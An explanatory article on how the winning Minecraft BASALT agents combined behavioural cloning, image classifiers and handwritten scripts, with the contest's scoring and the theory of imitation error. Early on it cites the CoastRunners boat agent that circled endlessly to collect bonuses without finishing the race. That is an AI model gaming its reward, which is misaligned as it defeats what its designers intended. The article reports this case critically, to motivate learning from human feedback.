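# Hybrid scripted and learned agents in the Minecraft BASALT and MineRL competitions

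## Minecraft contests for learning from human play

Minecraft is a video game in which players explore a landscape made of blocks, which they can dig up and build with. In two series of contests at NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference, entrants built agents (programs that play by themselves), and the organizers supplied recordings of people playing as training material. In MineRL Diamond, which ran from 2019 to 2021, the agents' only goal was to obtain a diamond. BASALT, the Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks, ran in 2021 and 2022 with four less precisely defined tasks, and people judged the results by watching videos.

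BASALT's organisers wanted agents that learn what to do from people, but both winners, team KAIROS in 2021 and team GoUp in 2022, entered hybrid agents. Each agent learned part of its behaviour from human data, and its team programmed the rest by hand.

### Tasks without a reward function

Researchers usually train game-playing agents by reinforcement learning. The designer writes a reward function, a rule that gives points for good results, and training adjusts the agent to earn more points. But an agent can score well without doing what the designer intended. In their plan for the first contest, *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) gave the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game where an agent could raise its score by circling forever to collect bonus items, never finishing the race. They argued that training treats the reward function as a complete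 and correct description of what the designer wants, although it is only evidence of that and may be wrong.

The organisers proposed drawing on more kinds of evidence through learning from human feedback. They use the term broadly, for any signal people give about what they want, including demonstrations and comparisons between two attempts. A demonstration records the images a person saw and the actions they took at each step of play. The organisers expected this approach to let engineers build systems for jobs that nobody can specify formally, and to let lawmakers require a system to match a reasonable person's idea of fairness without first defining fairness in code. They also expected progress here to help with value alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people actually have.

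Minecraft suited learning from human play because people pursue many different goals in it, so the world itself gives far less indication of the intended goal than many older test games do. In many Atari games, an agent that plays wrongly dies or gets stuck, so even an agent driven only by curiosity, with no reward, tends to score well. In Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, a constant reward was enough to reach about a third of expert performance, since staying upright goes along with doing well.

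The organisers described each task in a paragraph of English and deliberately left out any reward. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) gives the time limits below for the 2022 contest, at 20 steps per second. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), a later description of the 2022 data, gives the average lengths of the human demonstrations.

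| Task | What the agent has to do | Time limit | Average demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Starting on open plains, find a natural cave without digging down to it, and end the episode inside | 3 minutes (3,600 steps) | 60 seconds |
| MakeWaterfall | In steep hills, make a waterfall with a bucket of water, then move to a good viewpoint and take a "photograph" | 5 minutes (6,000 steps) | 84 seconds |
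| CreateVillageAnimalPen | Build a pen with a gate next to a village house and get at least two animals of one kind into it, without harming the village | 5 minutes (6,000 steps) | 119 seconds |
| BuildVillageHouse | Build a new house in the style of the village, without harming the village, then turn slowly to show it | 12 minutes (14,400 steps) | 391 seconds |

A program could check some of this, such as whether there are two sheep inside a fence, but "scenic" and "in the style of the village" are hard to check automatically.

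The agent also had to decide when to end the episode. In 2021 it did this by throwing a snowball, according to AIcrowd, the platform that hosted the contests; in 2022 it pressed the Escape key. In MakeWaterfall, the agent's view at that moment served as the photograph, so an agent that made a good waterfall but ended the episode facing a rock had photographed the rock instead. The ending action is rare in the human demonstrations. At 20 steps per second, it is one of about 1,200 steps in the average FindCave demonstration and one of about 7,800 in the average house demonstration. The demonstrations also don't always show the right time to stop. Milani and colleagues found 67 FindCave episodes in which the player reached a cave but explored it and went to look for others instead of ending the episode.

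### Behavioural cloning and accumulating error

The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which trains an agent by supervised learning to output the action a human took in the same situation. The basic form, described in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026), splits the recordings into pairs of an observation *o* and an action *a*. It then chooses the policy π (the agent's rule for picking actions) that maximises the sum of log π(*a* | *o*) over all pairs, which makes the recorded human actions as probable as possible. The method needs no reward and no practice in the game. BASALT's organisers supplied an agent trained this way as the baseline for entrants to beat.

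Its classic weakness lies in where the training examples come from. They all show situations that a competent player got into. Once the cloned agent makes a mistake it may face a scene that no demonstrator ever faced, where its training is little help, and the next mistake becomes more likely. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the resulting bound, which goes back to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. Suppose the agent disagrees with the expert with probability ε at each step, measured on situations the expert visits, and an episode lasts *T* steps, each costing between 0 and 1. Then

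J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε,

where J(π) is the expected total cost of the agent and J(π*) that of the expert.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the square informally. The chance that the first error falls on step *t* is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the agent never recovers, it loses all T − t + 1 steps from *t* onward. The first error can fall on any of *T* steps and lose up to *T* steps, so the expected loss, summed over all *t*, is at most of order T²ε, and never more than *T*, the length of the episode. Doubling the episode's length can therefore quadruple the expected number of lost steps.

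If an agent playing FindCave has an error rate of 0.1% per step, which would be excellent for most classifiers, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting through all 3,600 steps without one is 0.999^3600, or about 3%. On average the first error comes after 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds of play. For a house that takes the full 14,400 steps, the chance of making no errors is below one in a million. The bound guarantees nothing for FindCave at this error rate, because T²ε comes to 12,960, more than three times the cost of failing at every step. For the bound to limit the extra cost to a tenth of the cost of failing at every step, the agent could disagree with the expert only about once in 36,000 steps.

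An agent with a 3% chance of a clean run can still succeed more often than that, because most wrong steps in Minecraft are easy to correct. A player who veers left can veer back. Ross and colleagues define a quantity *u* as the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. They also propose DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which lets the learner play, asks the expert what it should have done in the situations it reached, adds the answers to the training data, and repeats. With enough rounds, the extra loss grows like uTε, in proportion to the length of the episode when *u* is small. A stray footstep has a small *u*, but ending the episode in the wrong place has a large one because nobody can take over afterwards.

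*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) later showed that cloning can work with an amount of data that grows only linearly with episode length. The result holds for cloning with the logarithmic loss given above and one set of parameters shared across all time steps, provided the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. If the expert's actions vary, as human players' do, the quadratic growth can return unless mistakes are recoverable. T²ε is best read as a worst case, and long tasks with irreversible moments come closer to it than other tasks do.

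Recent robotics experiments also provide context for BASALT. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) reports that compounding errors mattered a good deal when training used only 100 demonstrations, but with more data they mattered less than the expert's dependence on earlier events. The amount of data at which this changes may be different in Minecraft, since the paper concerns robot control. Lazzati and colleagues measured the expert's dependence on the past in 90 simulated manipulation tasks, where an observation from ten steps earlier predicted the human's action better than the current one did. Researchers still dispute how much of cloning's trouble comes from accumulating error. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) gave cloned policies an endless stream of new simulated data, and policies that chose one action at a time still failed almost completely on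 two tasks. Compounding error is one of several possible explanations.

The BASALT baseline had both problems and a third. It had no memory, so an agent in front of a waterfall could not tell whether it had made the waterfall or come across it. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025) describes the same ambiguity in the winning entry to a 2025 contest on household tasks for robots, because a robot holding a radio at the start of a task looks just like one holding it at the end. The third problem was that an agent can match the human at nearly every step and still leave out a rare action that the task requires. In the 2021 proposal, Shah and colleagues noted that their cloned agent had learned to go near waterfalls but did not typically create any, presumably because pouring water makes up a tiny fraction of the recorded actions.

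### Data, computing power and rules

In 2021 entrants received 40 to 80 demonstrations of each task. They could collect more data or other kinds of feedback, but the organisers checked the top entries by rerunning their training code, with at most four days of computing and ten hours of live human feedback in total for the four tasks. The organisers also removed files larger than 30 MB to stop teams from submitting models they had already trained. According to *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022), none of the top teams used live feedback, so their results did not depend on the interactive remedy that Ross and colleagues recommend.

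The 2022 contest provided much more data. Milani and colleagues report over 600 hours of demonstrations in their retrospective, but the itemised count in *BEDD*, by many of the same people, is 361 hours, in 13,928 videos totalling 651 GB. Even by the lower count, there were 5,466 videos for FindCave alone, roughly 70 to 140 times as many demonstrations as the year before. The house task gained less, with 778 episodes. Entrants also received VPT (Video PreTraining), a model that OpenAI had trained by behavioural cloning on about 70,000 hours of online video and that could already move about the Minecraft world.

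Computing power did not increase to match. The limits remained four days and ten hours, on a machine with 12 processor cores and a single Tesla K80 graphics card. The 30 MB limit now applied to the combined size of a team's own uploaded data and any pretrained models it brought, excluding VPT and the official demonstrations.

Neither year's rules prohibited handwritten code. The 2021 proposal described a "no-holds-barred" contest whose one firm restriction on method was that entrants could not read hidden information out of the game, such as whether the agent was in a village, even during training. Shah and colleagues hoped that counting all four tasks towards the final score would favour general techniques over "task-specific hard-coding", but no rule enforced this. AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022* rules explicitly allowed domain knowledge in both training and testing code, and gave as examples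 hard-coded rules for moving the player and computer vision for detecting objects.

### How people scored the agents

The tasks had no reward function to score agents automatically, so the organisers used human judges. They recorded each agent in the same set of Minecraft worlds. A judge read the task description, watched two agents attempt the task in the same world, and said which had done better or called a draw. The judges were a small group of hired contractors in 2021 and 65 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in 2022. The Mechanical Turk workers had to pass a test of basic Minecraft knowledge and give reasons for their choices. The organisers threw out 417 poor answers and kept 3,049.

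TrueSkill, a rating system, used the results of these matches to estimate each agent's skill, with a standard deviation for the uncertainty of that estimate. The estimate rises after a win and falls after a loss, and it changes more while it is still uncertain. In 2021, the remaining uncertainty for a single entry was typically around 0.7.

Each task had its own ratings, and the organisers had to combine four of them. The textbook method is to subtract the average and divide by the spread, (x − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the agents' ratings on that task. This goes wrong when everybody performs alike. Suppose the ratings on the house task have a spread of only 0.1. An agent 0.2 above the average would then get a normalised score of 2, a commanding lead made out of noise. So the organisers put a floor under the divisor and used

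(x − μ) / max(σ, 1),

which gives the same agent 0.2. They ranked teams by these scores combined across the four tasks. The floor has a side effect. A task on which nobody stands out hardly moves the final ranking, while one on which a single team pulls far ahead can move it a lot.

Scores from different years cannot be compared, so KAIROS's winning average of 0.67 and GoUp's of 0.73 do not show which agent was better. A TrueSkill rating comes entirely from matches within one group of agents, and the normalised score measures distance from that group's average. The 2021 leaderboard consists of ten teams and the baseline, whereas in 2022 the judges also saw two expert human players and an agent that acted at random. About 80% of verdicts were draws in 2021, against 28% to 44% in 2022, depending on the task. Milani and colleagues note that the switch from contractors to Mechanical Turk workers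 may account for this difference.

### A sister contest with a reward

MineRL Diamond, the older contest, also supplied human demonstrations, but to help agents reach a fully specified goal with less practice, under a fixed budget of computing and game steps. A player has to obtain a chain of simpler items before getting a diamond, and the contest specified the goal by rewarding each item. The organisers also restricted entrants' methods to keep them from building their own knowledge of Minecraft into the agents, which makes the contest a useful comparison for BASALT.

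BASALT entrants were welcome to use hand-coded knowledge, and a judge watching an agent build a fence could not tell whether a trained network or handwritten code had placed it. Looking back on the 2022 contest, Milani and colleagues conceded that contests of this kind usually leave a way to place high "without meaningfully following the intent". It is unclear what the hybrid winners showed about learning from people. They may still have learned a great deal from human data, but the code may also have been needed because demonstrations failed to convey the tasks, or because teams lacked data and computing power.

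## How the winning hybrid agents worked

KAIROS and GoUp both trained neural networks to move through the Minecraft world and recognise what was on the screen, and used handwritten code to decide what the agent should do next. The two teams divided the work between networks and code differently. Voggite, which came third in 2022, used a trained network for much more of the agent's behaviour.

Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues built the KAIROS agent and describe it in *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (2022). At each step, the agent received a 64-by-64-pixel colour image and a list of the items it was carrying. It returned the keys to press and the angle by which to turn the camera. The team trained two networks, a navigation policy and a state classifier. They hand-wrote code to estimate the agent's position, subroutines for jobs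 such as placing a waterfall, and a state machine for each task. The state machine determined at every step whether the navigation policy or one of the subroutines controlled the agent.

### A navigation policy that could only move

KAIROS used behavioural cloning only for its navigation policy. The team trained a separate policy for each task on the organisers' demonstrations, using a convolutional network, a standard design for processing images. According to Shah and colleagues, the team masked out every recorded action unrelated to movement before training. If a player walked forwards while placing a fence, the network learned only from the walking.

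The policy therefore never had to learn the rare actions that the organisers' baseline tended to leave out, such as pouring water. Its mistakes, such as wrong turns, also did less harm because it could not end the episode in the wrong place.

Some information about the task remained after the masking, because people walk differently depending on what they are looking for. Goecks and colleagues relied on the cloned policy to take the agent up into the mountains in MakeWaterfall and to walk into the cave in FindCave, since their published list of steps has no instruction for approaching a visible cave. The team did not write down where a person would go to find a cave, so whatever the agent learned about that came from the demonstrations.

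Entering deep water was a harder mistake to recover from, so the team wrote a subroutine that got the agent out whenever the state classifier detected swimming. But the classifier had no label for swimming, so the trigger was presumably the nearest label, "danger ahead", which meant that a large body of water was in view.

### Thirteen labels for what the agent sees

KAIROS's state machine used a state classifier to detect from the image whether the agent was in a cave, on a mountain or near animals, because the rules barred teams from reading this information from the game. To train the classifier, people viewed frames from the demonstrations in a small program the team had made and pressed a key for each label that applied. They labelled 81,888 images, equivalent to 68 minutes of play.

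A designer who knew the tasks chose the labels. There were thirteen, or twelve by Shah and colleagues' count, which leaves out "none".

| Label | What the image shows | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing relevant | 54.47% |
| Animals | A pig, horse, cow, sheep or chicken | 9.38% |
| Open space | Flat ground about six blocks square | 7.33% |
| Facing wall | An obstacle too high to jump | 4.55% |
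| Mountain | A whole mountain, usually far away | 4.38% |
| Good pen view | A pen with animals in it | 4.12% |
| At the top | A cliff, seen from a mountain top | 3.97% |
| Danger ahead | A large body of water | 3.83% |
| Good waterfall view | Water | 3.16% |
| Good house view | A house | 2.58% |
| Cave | A cave in front of the agent | 1.39% |
| Inside cave | The inside of a cave | 1.29% |
| Animals inside pen | The lured animals, seen from within the pen | 0.81% |

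The published shares add up to slightly more than 100%. Several labels serve more than one task, which saved labelling work. For example, "open space" marks ground suitable for either a pen or a house.

The classifier labelled each image as a whole, and one image could have several labels, such as animals and open space. The "animals" label didn't show where the animals were, how many there were, or what kind they were. Goecks and colleagues considered object detectors such as YOLO (You Only Look Once), which also mark where each object is, but decided that the images were too small for one.

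The uneven shares made training harder. A network that always answered "none" would match more than half of the labels and be useless to the state machine. The team therefore sampled rare classes more often, giving class *i* the probability

P(x_i) = 1 − N_i / M,

where N_i is the number of labels in that class and M is the total for all classes. For "none" this gives 1 − 0.5447, or about 0.46, and for "animals inside pen" it gives 0.99. The thirteen values add up to about 12, so they only work as probabilities after dividing by that sum. Training would then draw "none" about 3.8% of the time and "animals inside pen" about 8.3% of the time. The rarest class would come up ten times as often as its share of the labels, and the commonest a fourteenth as often.

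That calculation follows Goecks and colleagues' wording of the formula, in which the weights set the probability of picking each class, and an image is then drawn from the chosen class. If the code instead applied the same weights to individual images, "none" would still have supplied about 36% of the training examples. Either way, sampling a rare class more often only repeats the images already in it. "Animals inside pen" had roughly 660 images, many of which probably showed the same few pens from almost the same angle.

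The team used 80% of the images for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. Goecks and colleagues don't report the finished classifier's accuracy, which makes the design harder to judge because the state machine acted on the classifier's predictions.

### Estimating position from the agent's own actions

The rules also kept the agent from seeing its coordinates, but in the animal pen task it had to fetch animals and find its way back to the pen. KAIROS estimated the agent's position by adding up its movements from the start of the episode. Goecks and colleagues call this estimated odometry.

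A player walks at 4.317 metres a second, according to the Minecraft Wiki, which at 20 frames a second makes 0.216 metres per frame. Sprinting makes it 0.281 metres, and sprinting while jumping 0.356. The agent's heading, θ, is the sum of all the horizontal camera turns it has made. For every frame in which the agent moves forwards, the module updates its estimate of the position:

x ← x + d cos θ

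y ← y + d sin θ

Here *d* is the distance per frame. If north is 90°, one frame of walking north from the start changes the estimate from (0, 0) to (0, 0.216).

Whenever the state classifier recognised something relevant, the module stored the label with a position. Over an episode, these records formed a map of where the agent had come across animals, water, caves and open ground. The map could only be approximate, because each label described a whole image and did not include the distance to the thing in it.

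A larger error came from counting the agent's commands even when they had no effect. If the agent walked into a wall for five seconds, it would stay in place, but the module would count 100 frames of walking and add 100 × 0.216 = 21.6 metres. A Minecraft block is one metre wide, so this error is more than three times the width of the open space that the team looked for when placing a pen. Five seconds of sprinting and jumping against the wall would add 35.6 metres.

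The module never corrects this error. Suppose the pen is at (0, 0) and the agent goes north for what the module records as 40 metres, including those five seconds at the wall. The agent is actually 18.4 metres from the pen. When it returns, the code sends it 40 metres south, so it ends up 21.6 metres south of the pen.

Goecks and colleagues write that they couldn't reliably detect when the agent was stuck, even though "facing wall" was one of the classifier's labels. They also had to assume flat ground. The heading estimate was more reliable because the agent sets its camera turns in degrees, so the module only had to add them up.

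The navigation policy did not use the estimate. *Learning Mobile Manipulation* (Watkins, 2022), a dissertation by a team member, explains that the estimate was meant for steps in which the agent had to return to an earlier place. In the published lists of steps, only the animal pen task has such steps, so a drifting estimate did little harm in the other three tasks.

### How the state machine ended FindCave

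In FindCave, KAIROS's navigation policy walks the agent around until the state classifier is confident that the agent is inside a cave. The state machine then runs a subroutine that takes out a snowball and throws it, ending the episode. The separate "cave" label, for a cave in front of the agent, doesn't trigger the throw.

A purely cloned agent has to learn when to throw from the demonstrations, and the 40 to 80 demonstrations of the task gave it at most about 80 examples. The hybrid agent's state classifier learned to recognise cave interiors from around 1,050 labelled images, and the code then made the agent stop when the classifier detected one.

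Robot experiments in Watkins's dissertation give some support for separating navigation from the decision to stop. One network steers a robot through simulated buildings, and another, the goal checker, decides whether it has arrived. Watkins compares KAIROS's state classifier to this goal checker. When the steering network also had to decide whether it had arrived, it sometimes stopped too early and sometimes went past the target without stopping. Using a separate goal checker raised the success rate by 20 to 50 percentage points. The networks learned from about three million images of five buildings, so the size of the gain could be very different in Minecraft, but a cloned agent can make the same two errors in FindCave.

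A single false report of a cave from the classifier could also end the episode. If it wrongly reported "inside cave" on one frame in a thousand, and the errors were independent, the chance of searching for a minute (1,200 frames) without a false alarm would be 0.999^1200, or about 30%. The true risk depends on how confident the classifier had to be before the agent made the throw. Errors also tend to cluster on neighbouring frames, which makes a false alarm during that minute less likely than this calculation suggests. The decision to throw was still irreversible, but it now depended on an image classifier that people could train on as many images as they had time to label.

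### Scripts and recordings for building

In MakeWaterfall, the navigation policy searches for a place in the mountains. Once the classifier outputs "at the top", handwritten code controls every action. The agent places a few extra blocks to make the waterfall taller, looks down, takes out the water bucket and empties it. It then walks forwards to get away from the water, turns round and throws the snowball to take a picture of the waterfall.

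The state machine also gave the agent the memory that the organisers' baseline lacked, because the code took the picture only after it had run the step that poured the water. Going by the published steps, the agent didn't check the result. The classifier had a label for a good view of a waterfall, but it doesn't appear in those steps, and the agent photographed whatever was in view after it turned round.

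Building a pen or a house takes a much longer sequence of actions. The team had the agent repeat the actions a human player had taken while building in one of the demonstrations, instead of writing the sequence itself. This used human data but involved no learning, and the agent didn't use the image to adjust its actions.

Playback depends on the ground matching the ground in the recording. If a bump stops the agent one block short, it continues from the wrong place, and later blocks can be misplaced or have nothing to attach to. This explains why the state machine waited for "open space" before it started building. Playback also reproduces the house the player built, whatever the village looks like, although BuildVillageHouse requires a house in the village's style.

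KAIROS used the same demonstrations to train the navigation policies by behavioural cloning, to supply pictures for labelling, and to provide sequences to replay.

### The animal pen, step by step

CreateVillageAnimalPen is the one task that used all of KAIROS's parts. Goecks and colleagues give the sequence as follows.

1. The navigation policy controls the agent as it looks for somewhere to build. The state classifier examines the images along the way, and the position module keeps track of the agent's movements and notes where it has seen animals.
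2. The classifier reports "open space". The state machine stops the navigation policy and starts the recorded subroutine, which builds the pen.
3. The state machine consults the map. If the agent has already seen animals, a handwritten subroutine steers it to the nearest recorded sighting, relying on the position estimate. If it hasn't, the navigation policy takes over again and searches for some.
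4. When the agent gets there, a handwritten subroutine puts food in its hand to make the animals follow.
5. Another handwritten subroutine leads the agent back to the pen, again relying on the position estimate.
6. With the agent and the animals in the pen, the code moves the agent out, turns it round and throws the snowball.

The cloned policy controls the agent only while it is searching, in the first step and sometimes in the third. The agent uses the recording and the code for the steps specific to the animal-pen task.

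This sequence could fail even if both networks worked perfectly. The animals may have wandered off since the agent saw them. If an obstacle blocks the agent on the way there or back, the estimate counts distance it didn't travel, and the agent then misses the pen. In Minecraft, cows and sheep follow wheat, pigs follow carrots and chickens follow seeds, but the classifier had a single label for all of these animals and horses. The code therefore couldn't determine from the label which food to hold, or whether the two animals in view were of the same kind, as the task required.

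The list of steps also omits closing the gate, although Goecks and colleagues say the task requires locking the animals in. They describe luring more cautiously than building, writing that the agent builds the pen and then "attempts" to lure the animals back to it.

### GoUp's detectors and building scripts

GoUp's 2022 agent had much the same overall plan as KAIROS's. According to Milani and colleagues, the team noticed that in all four tasks the agent walks around, searches for a target and then does a job there. GoUp scripted whatever a person could express precisely in code and used machine learning for the rest, whereas KAIROS had written subroutines where the demonstrations contained too few examples to learn from. In practice, both teams used machine learning for movement and recognition and scripts for building.

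GoUp fine-tuned VPT for movement by training it further on a smaller new dataset, the organisers' FindCave videos. People playing FindCave mostly walk and look around, so the videos gave the model examples of exploring with little building mixed in. This probably had a similar effect to KAIROS's masking.

GoUp also labelled images from the organisers' videos, but it trained separate networks for different targets.

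| Target | Type of network | Labelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Caves and holes | Object detector | 10,000 |
| Animals | Object detector | 4,000 |
| Flat ground | Classifier | 10,000 (5,000 flat, 5,000 not flat) |
| Mountain tops | Classifier | 1,750 (250 mountain tops, 1,500 others) |

This comes to 25,750 images, less than a third of KAIROS's total. The gap in human effort may have been smaller, because labellers for an object detector usually draw a box around each object, while KAIROS's labellers only pressed keys. GoUp avoided some of KAIROS's trouble with uneven classes by choosing images for each target. More than half of KAIROS's labels were "none", whereas GoUp's flat-ground set was split evenly.

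For animals, GoUp fine-tuned YOLOv5, a later version of the kind of detector that KAIROS had judged unsuitable for its small images. The detector identified each animal's type and position in the image, neither of which KAIROS's whole-image label provided. Code can use the type to choose the right food and check that two animals match, and the position to turn the agent towards a visible animal without consulting a map.

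To detect flat ground where a fence could go, GoUp fine-tuned MobileNet, a network designed to be small enough for phones, which suited the contest's 30 MB upload limit. When MobileNet detected flat ground, a script checked the result by making the agent perform some actions and comparing the images from before and after. Milani and colleagues don't detail the comparison, but the idea is presumably that if the agent tries to walk forwards and the image hardly changes, something is in the way.

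The same script could improve the site by digging out blocks or filling gaps. If the ground still wasn't flat, the agent moved to a new area and began again. KAIROS's agent started building as soon as its classifier labelled an area as open space, so one wrong label could spoil the pen. GoUp's agent had hand-written code that let it detect and respond to a classifier error.

GoUp's agent also relied on the game image when building houses. The team wrote a series of macros, each a fixed sequence of actions that built one part of the house, such as its pillars, walls or door. The agent identified the current building stage from the image and ran the macro for that stage. The house design was as fixed as a recorded one, but the agent could check its progress between parts.

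Before placing blocks, the agent had to face the right way. On a wall six blocks long, an error of 5° in direction puts the far end off by 6 × tan 5°, or about half a block, which is enough for the last blocks to land in the wrong row. GoUp corrected the direction with a Hough transform, an old technique from computer vision for finding straight lines in an image. The program first picks out the pixels that lie on edges. Any straight line can be written as

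ρ = x cos φ + y sin φ,

where ρ is the line's distance from a fixed corner of the image and φ is the angle of the perpendicular to it. Each edge pixel (x, y) casts a vote for every pair of ρ and φ that satisfies the equation, in other words for every line that could pass through it. Pixels along a real edge all vote for the same pair, so real edges get the most votes. Minecraft's blocks are cubes on a fixed grid, and the angles of their edges on the screen therefore show how far the agent has to turn to line up with the grid.

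All of this used only the game image, as the rules required. A state machine controlled the sequence, as in KAIROS. In the animal pen task, it switched between VPT for walking, YOLOv5 for finding animals, MobileNet for finding a site, and the scripts for everything else, including building the fence.

### Voggite's trigger actions

Voggite built on the organisers' 2022 baseline, which fine-tuned VPT by behavioural cloning. The team first ran all the demonstrations through VPT and stored the embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise what the network extracted from the images. It then trained a small policy to predict the human's action from these embeddings. VPT had to process each demonstration only once, so the team could test new versions of the small policy quickly.

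Voggite also weighted actions in training according to their frequency, so that rare but important ones counted more. With weights exactly inverse to frequency, the one press of Escape in an average FindCave demonstration would count as much as all the other 1,200 or so steps together. KAIROS had rebalanced its image labels for a similar reason, but it scripted the rare actions, while voggite still tried to learn them.

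Voggite's handwritten code changed the agent's behaviour after actions that mark the start of a new stage in a task. In MakeWaterfall, emptying the bucket means that the waterfall is finished and the agent should climb down to take its picture. The team listed these trigger actions and how each should change the agent's later behaviour. For example, once the agent started building, the code made it less likely to move forwards.

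Milani and colleagues describe the adjustment in words. One simple way to write it would be

π′(*a*) ∝ w(*a*) π(*a*),

where π(*a*) is the probability that the trained policy gives to action *a*, and w(*a*) is a factor that a person sets for the current stage. Suppose the policy gives moving forwards a probability of 0.6, and the factor is 0.1 for moving forwards and 1 for everything else. The new probability is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.4), or about 0.13. The agent can still walk if the policy strongly favours it, but it will mostly do something else.

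Trigger actions partly made up for the baseline's missing memory. An agent that has emptied its bucket behaves differently from one that has just come across a waterfall, even if both see the same image. KAIROS got the same benefit from its state machine, but had to script the whole stage. In voggite's agent, the trained policy still chose the actions, and the code changed their probabilities.

Voggite's lighter approach depended more heavily on cloning. KAIROS's code emptied the bucket whenever the classifier detected a mountain top, whereas voggite's trigger could take effect only if the trained policy had already emptied the bucket. The team planned to replace the hand-coded triggers with hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns when to switch from one stage of behaviour to another.

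### The parts of the three agents

The table sorts the parts by where they came from. "Recorded" covers human actions that an agent replayed without any training.

| Source | KAIROS (2021) | GoUp (2022) | Voggite (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from demonstrations | A navigation policy for each task, limited to movement | VPT, fine-tuned on FindCave videos, for movement | A small policy trained on VPT embeddings, for all actions |
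| Learned from labelled images | A state classifier with 13 labels (81,888 images) | Detectors for caves, holes and animals; classifiers for flat ground and mountain tops (25,750 images) | None reported |
| Recorded | Building the pen and the house | None reported | None reported |
| Hand-written | State machine, position estimate, making the waterfall, luring animals, escaping from water, ending the episode | State machine, checking and levelling the ground, house-building macros, alignment by Hough transform | Trigger actions and the changes in behaviour that follow them |

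## The case that the hybrids succeeded in learning from humans

KAIROS's members describe their 2021 win as a success for learning from people. They say that people can show an agent what they want in ways other than demonstrations, and that the team did well because it used some of those ways too.

### The argument from hybrid intelligence

Goecks and colleagues call their approach "hybrid intelligence", meaning a combination of machine learning and knowledge engineering, which is writing what people know about a task into a program. They argue that an agent that learns a complex task end to end, from images to actions, needs a great deal of high-quality data, and in a contest without rewards people have to record or label all of it. People already know how the task divides into parts, so if they write that division into the program, the agent has to learn only the parts that suit learning.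 For KAIROS these were reactive skills such as walking around obstacles, which other researchers had already taught agents from demonstrations.

Goecks and colleagues claim that this approach has an advantage when experts understand the parts of the task and human feedback data is limited. Both conditions held in BASALT. The following case for the hybrids combines their reasoning with the organisers' definitions.

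1. People can convey a task by demonstrating it, labelling images, comparing attempts or explaining how it breaks down into steps.
2. BASALT's organisers wanted agents that use such information, and they let entrants use any method.
3. The hybrid teams used labels and a human breakdown of each task as well as demonstrations. Teams that relied on pure imitation used only the demonstrations.
4. The hybrids therefore learned from humans, and from more kinds of human information than their rivals did.

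The case is weakest where supporters treat using human information as learning from it. Goecks and colleagues call the image labels human feedback, but they call the state machine and the scripts knowledge engineering. Supporters who count the whole agent as a product of learning from humans therefore need a broader definition than the team's.

### Did KAIROS use more human data than its rivals?

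Young (2022) interviewed the team's leader, David Watkins, in *Columbia Engineering Students Win 1st Place in NeurIPS Minecraft Challenge*, an article for Columbia University's engineering school. Watkins said other teams "tried to avoid using human-generated data as much as possible", whereas his team embraced it. He believed his team's experience with human-in-the-loop learning had helped it win. He said most researchers avoid such methods because collecting demonstrations is difficult and slow.

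The organisers' account of the other prize winners supports part of this. According to Shah and colleagues, the runner-up, obsidian, used no labels or other human input beyond the official demonstrations. NotYourRL, in third place, had planned to train a reward model (a network that estimates how good a piece of play is) on human comparisons of short clips, but the team ran out of time and generated the comparisons automatically. They ranked any human clip above any agent clip, any agent clip above random play, and later moments in an episode above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these rankings correctly more than 80% of the time on every task, but it didn't visibly improve the agent, so the team left it out. Shah and colleagues thought that real human judgements would probably have helped.

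KAIROS collected human data that its closest rivals did without. At one second per image, labelling its 81,888 images would have taken about 23 hours.

But those rivals also learned from human data. Obsidian trained its agent to imitate the full demonstrations, and NotYourRL's final agent was also trained by imitation. Obsidian's network had a memory, which let it learn to stay near a new waterfall and then end the episode, a sequence that KAIROS had scripted. Obsidian's agent learned a wider range of actions from human data than KAIROS's did, although KAIROS used more of it overall.

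Watkins spoke of 88,000 hand-labelled annotations from over 200 videos, while the team's paper, by Goecks and colleagues, reports 81,888 labelled images. The figures differ by about 7%, too little to affect the argument. The simplest explanation is that one image could have several labels, which would mean an average of about 1.07 per image. The published class shares don't settle whether this is right. They add up to 101.26%, so if they are shares of the images, the team assigned only about 82,900 labels, which leaves some 5,100 annotations unexplained. Goecks and colleagues call them shares of the labels, but those should add up to 100% and wouldn't show how many labels each image had. Watkins may also have included images that the team later dropped, or rounded from memory.

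### Whether handwritten code counts as feedback

*The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild et al., 2021), the proposal for the first contest, defines feedback as "any form of information about the designer's intent". Handwritten code easily fits this definition, because a programmer who makes the agent stop inside a cave has put part of the task description into the code.

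For a survey of the different kinds of feedback, the organisers refer to Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020). *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* treats every kind as a choice from a set of options, and the choice is evidence of what the person wants. When somebody compares two attempts, the set contains those two attempts. When somebody gives a demonstration, it contains every course of action they could have shown. When somebody switches a robot off, the options are switching it off and letting it carry on.

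To draw conclusions from a choice, the robot needs a way to translate each option into behaviour. Jeon and colleagues call this translation the grounding, ψ. If each option *c* corresponds to one course of action ψ(*c*), and *r* measures how much the person values it, then the probability of choosing *c** from the set *C* is

P(*c** | *r*, *C*) = exp(β *r*(ψ(*c**))) / Σ exp(β *r*(ψ(*c*))),

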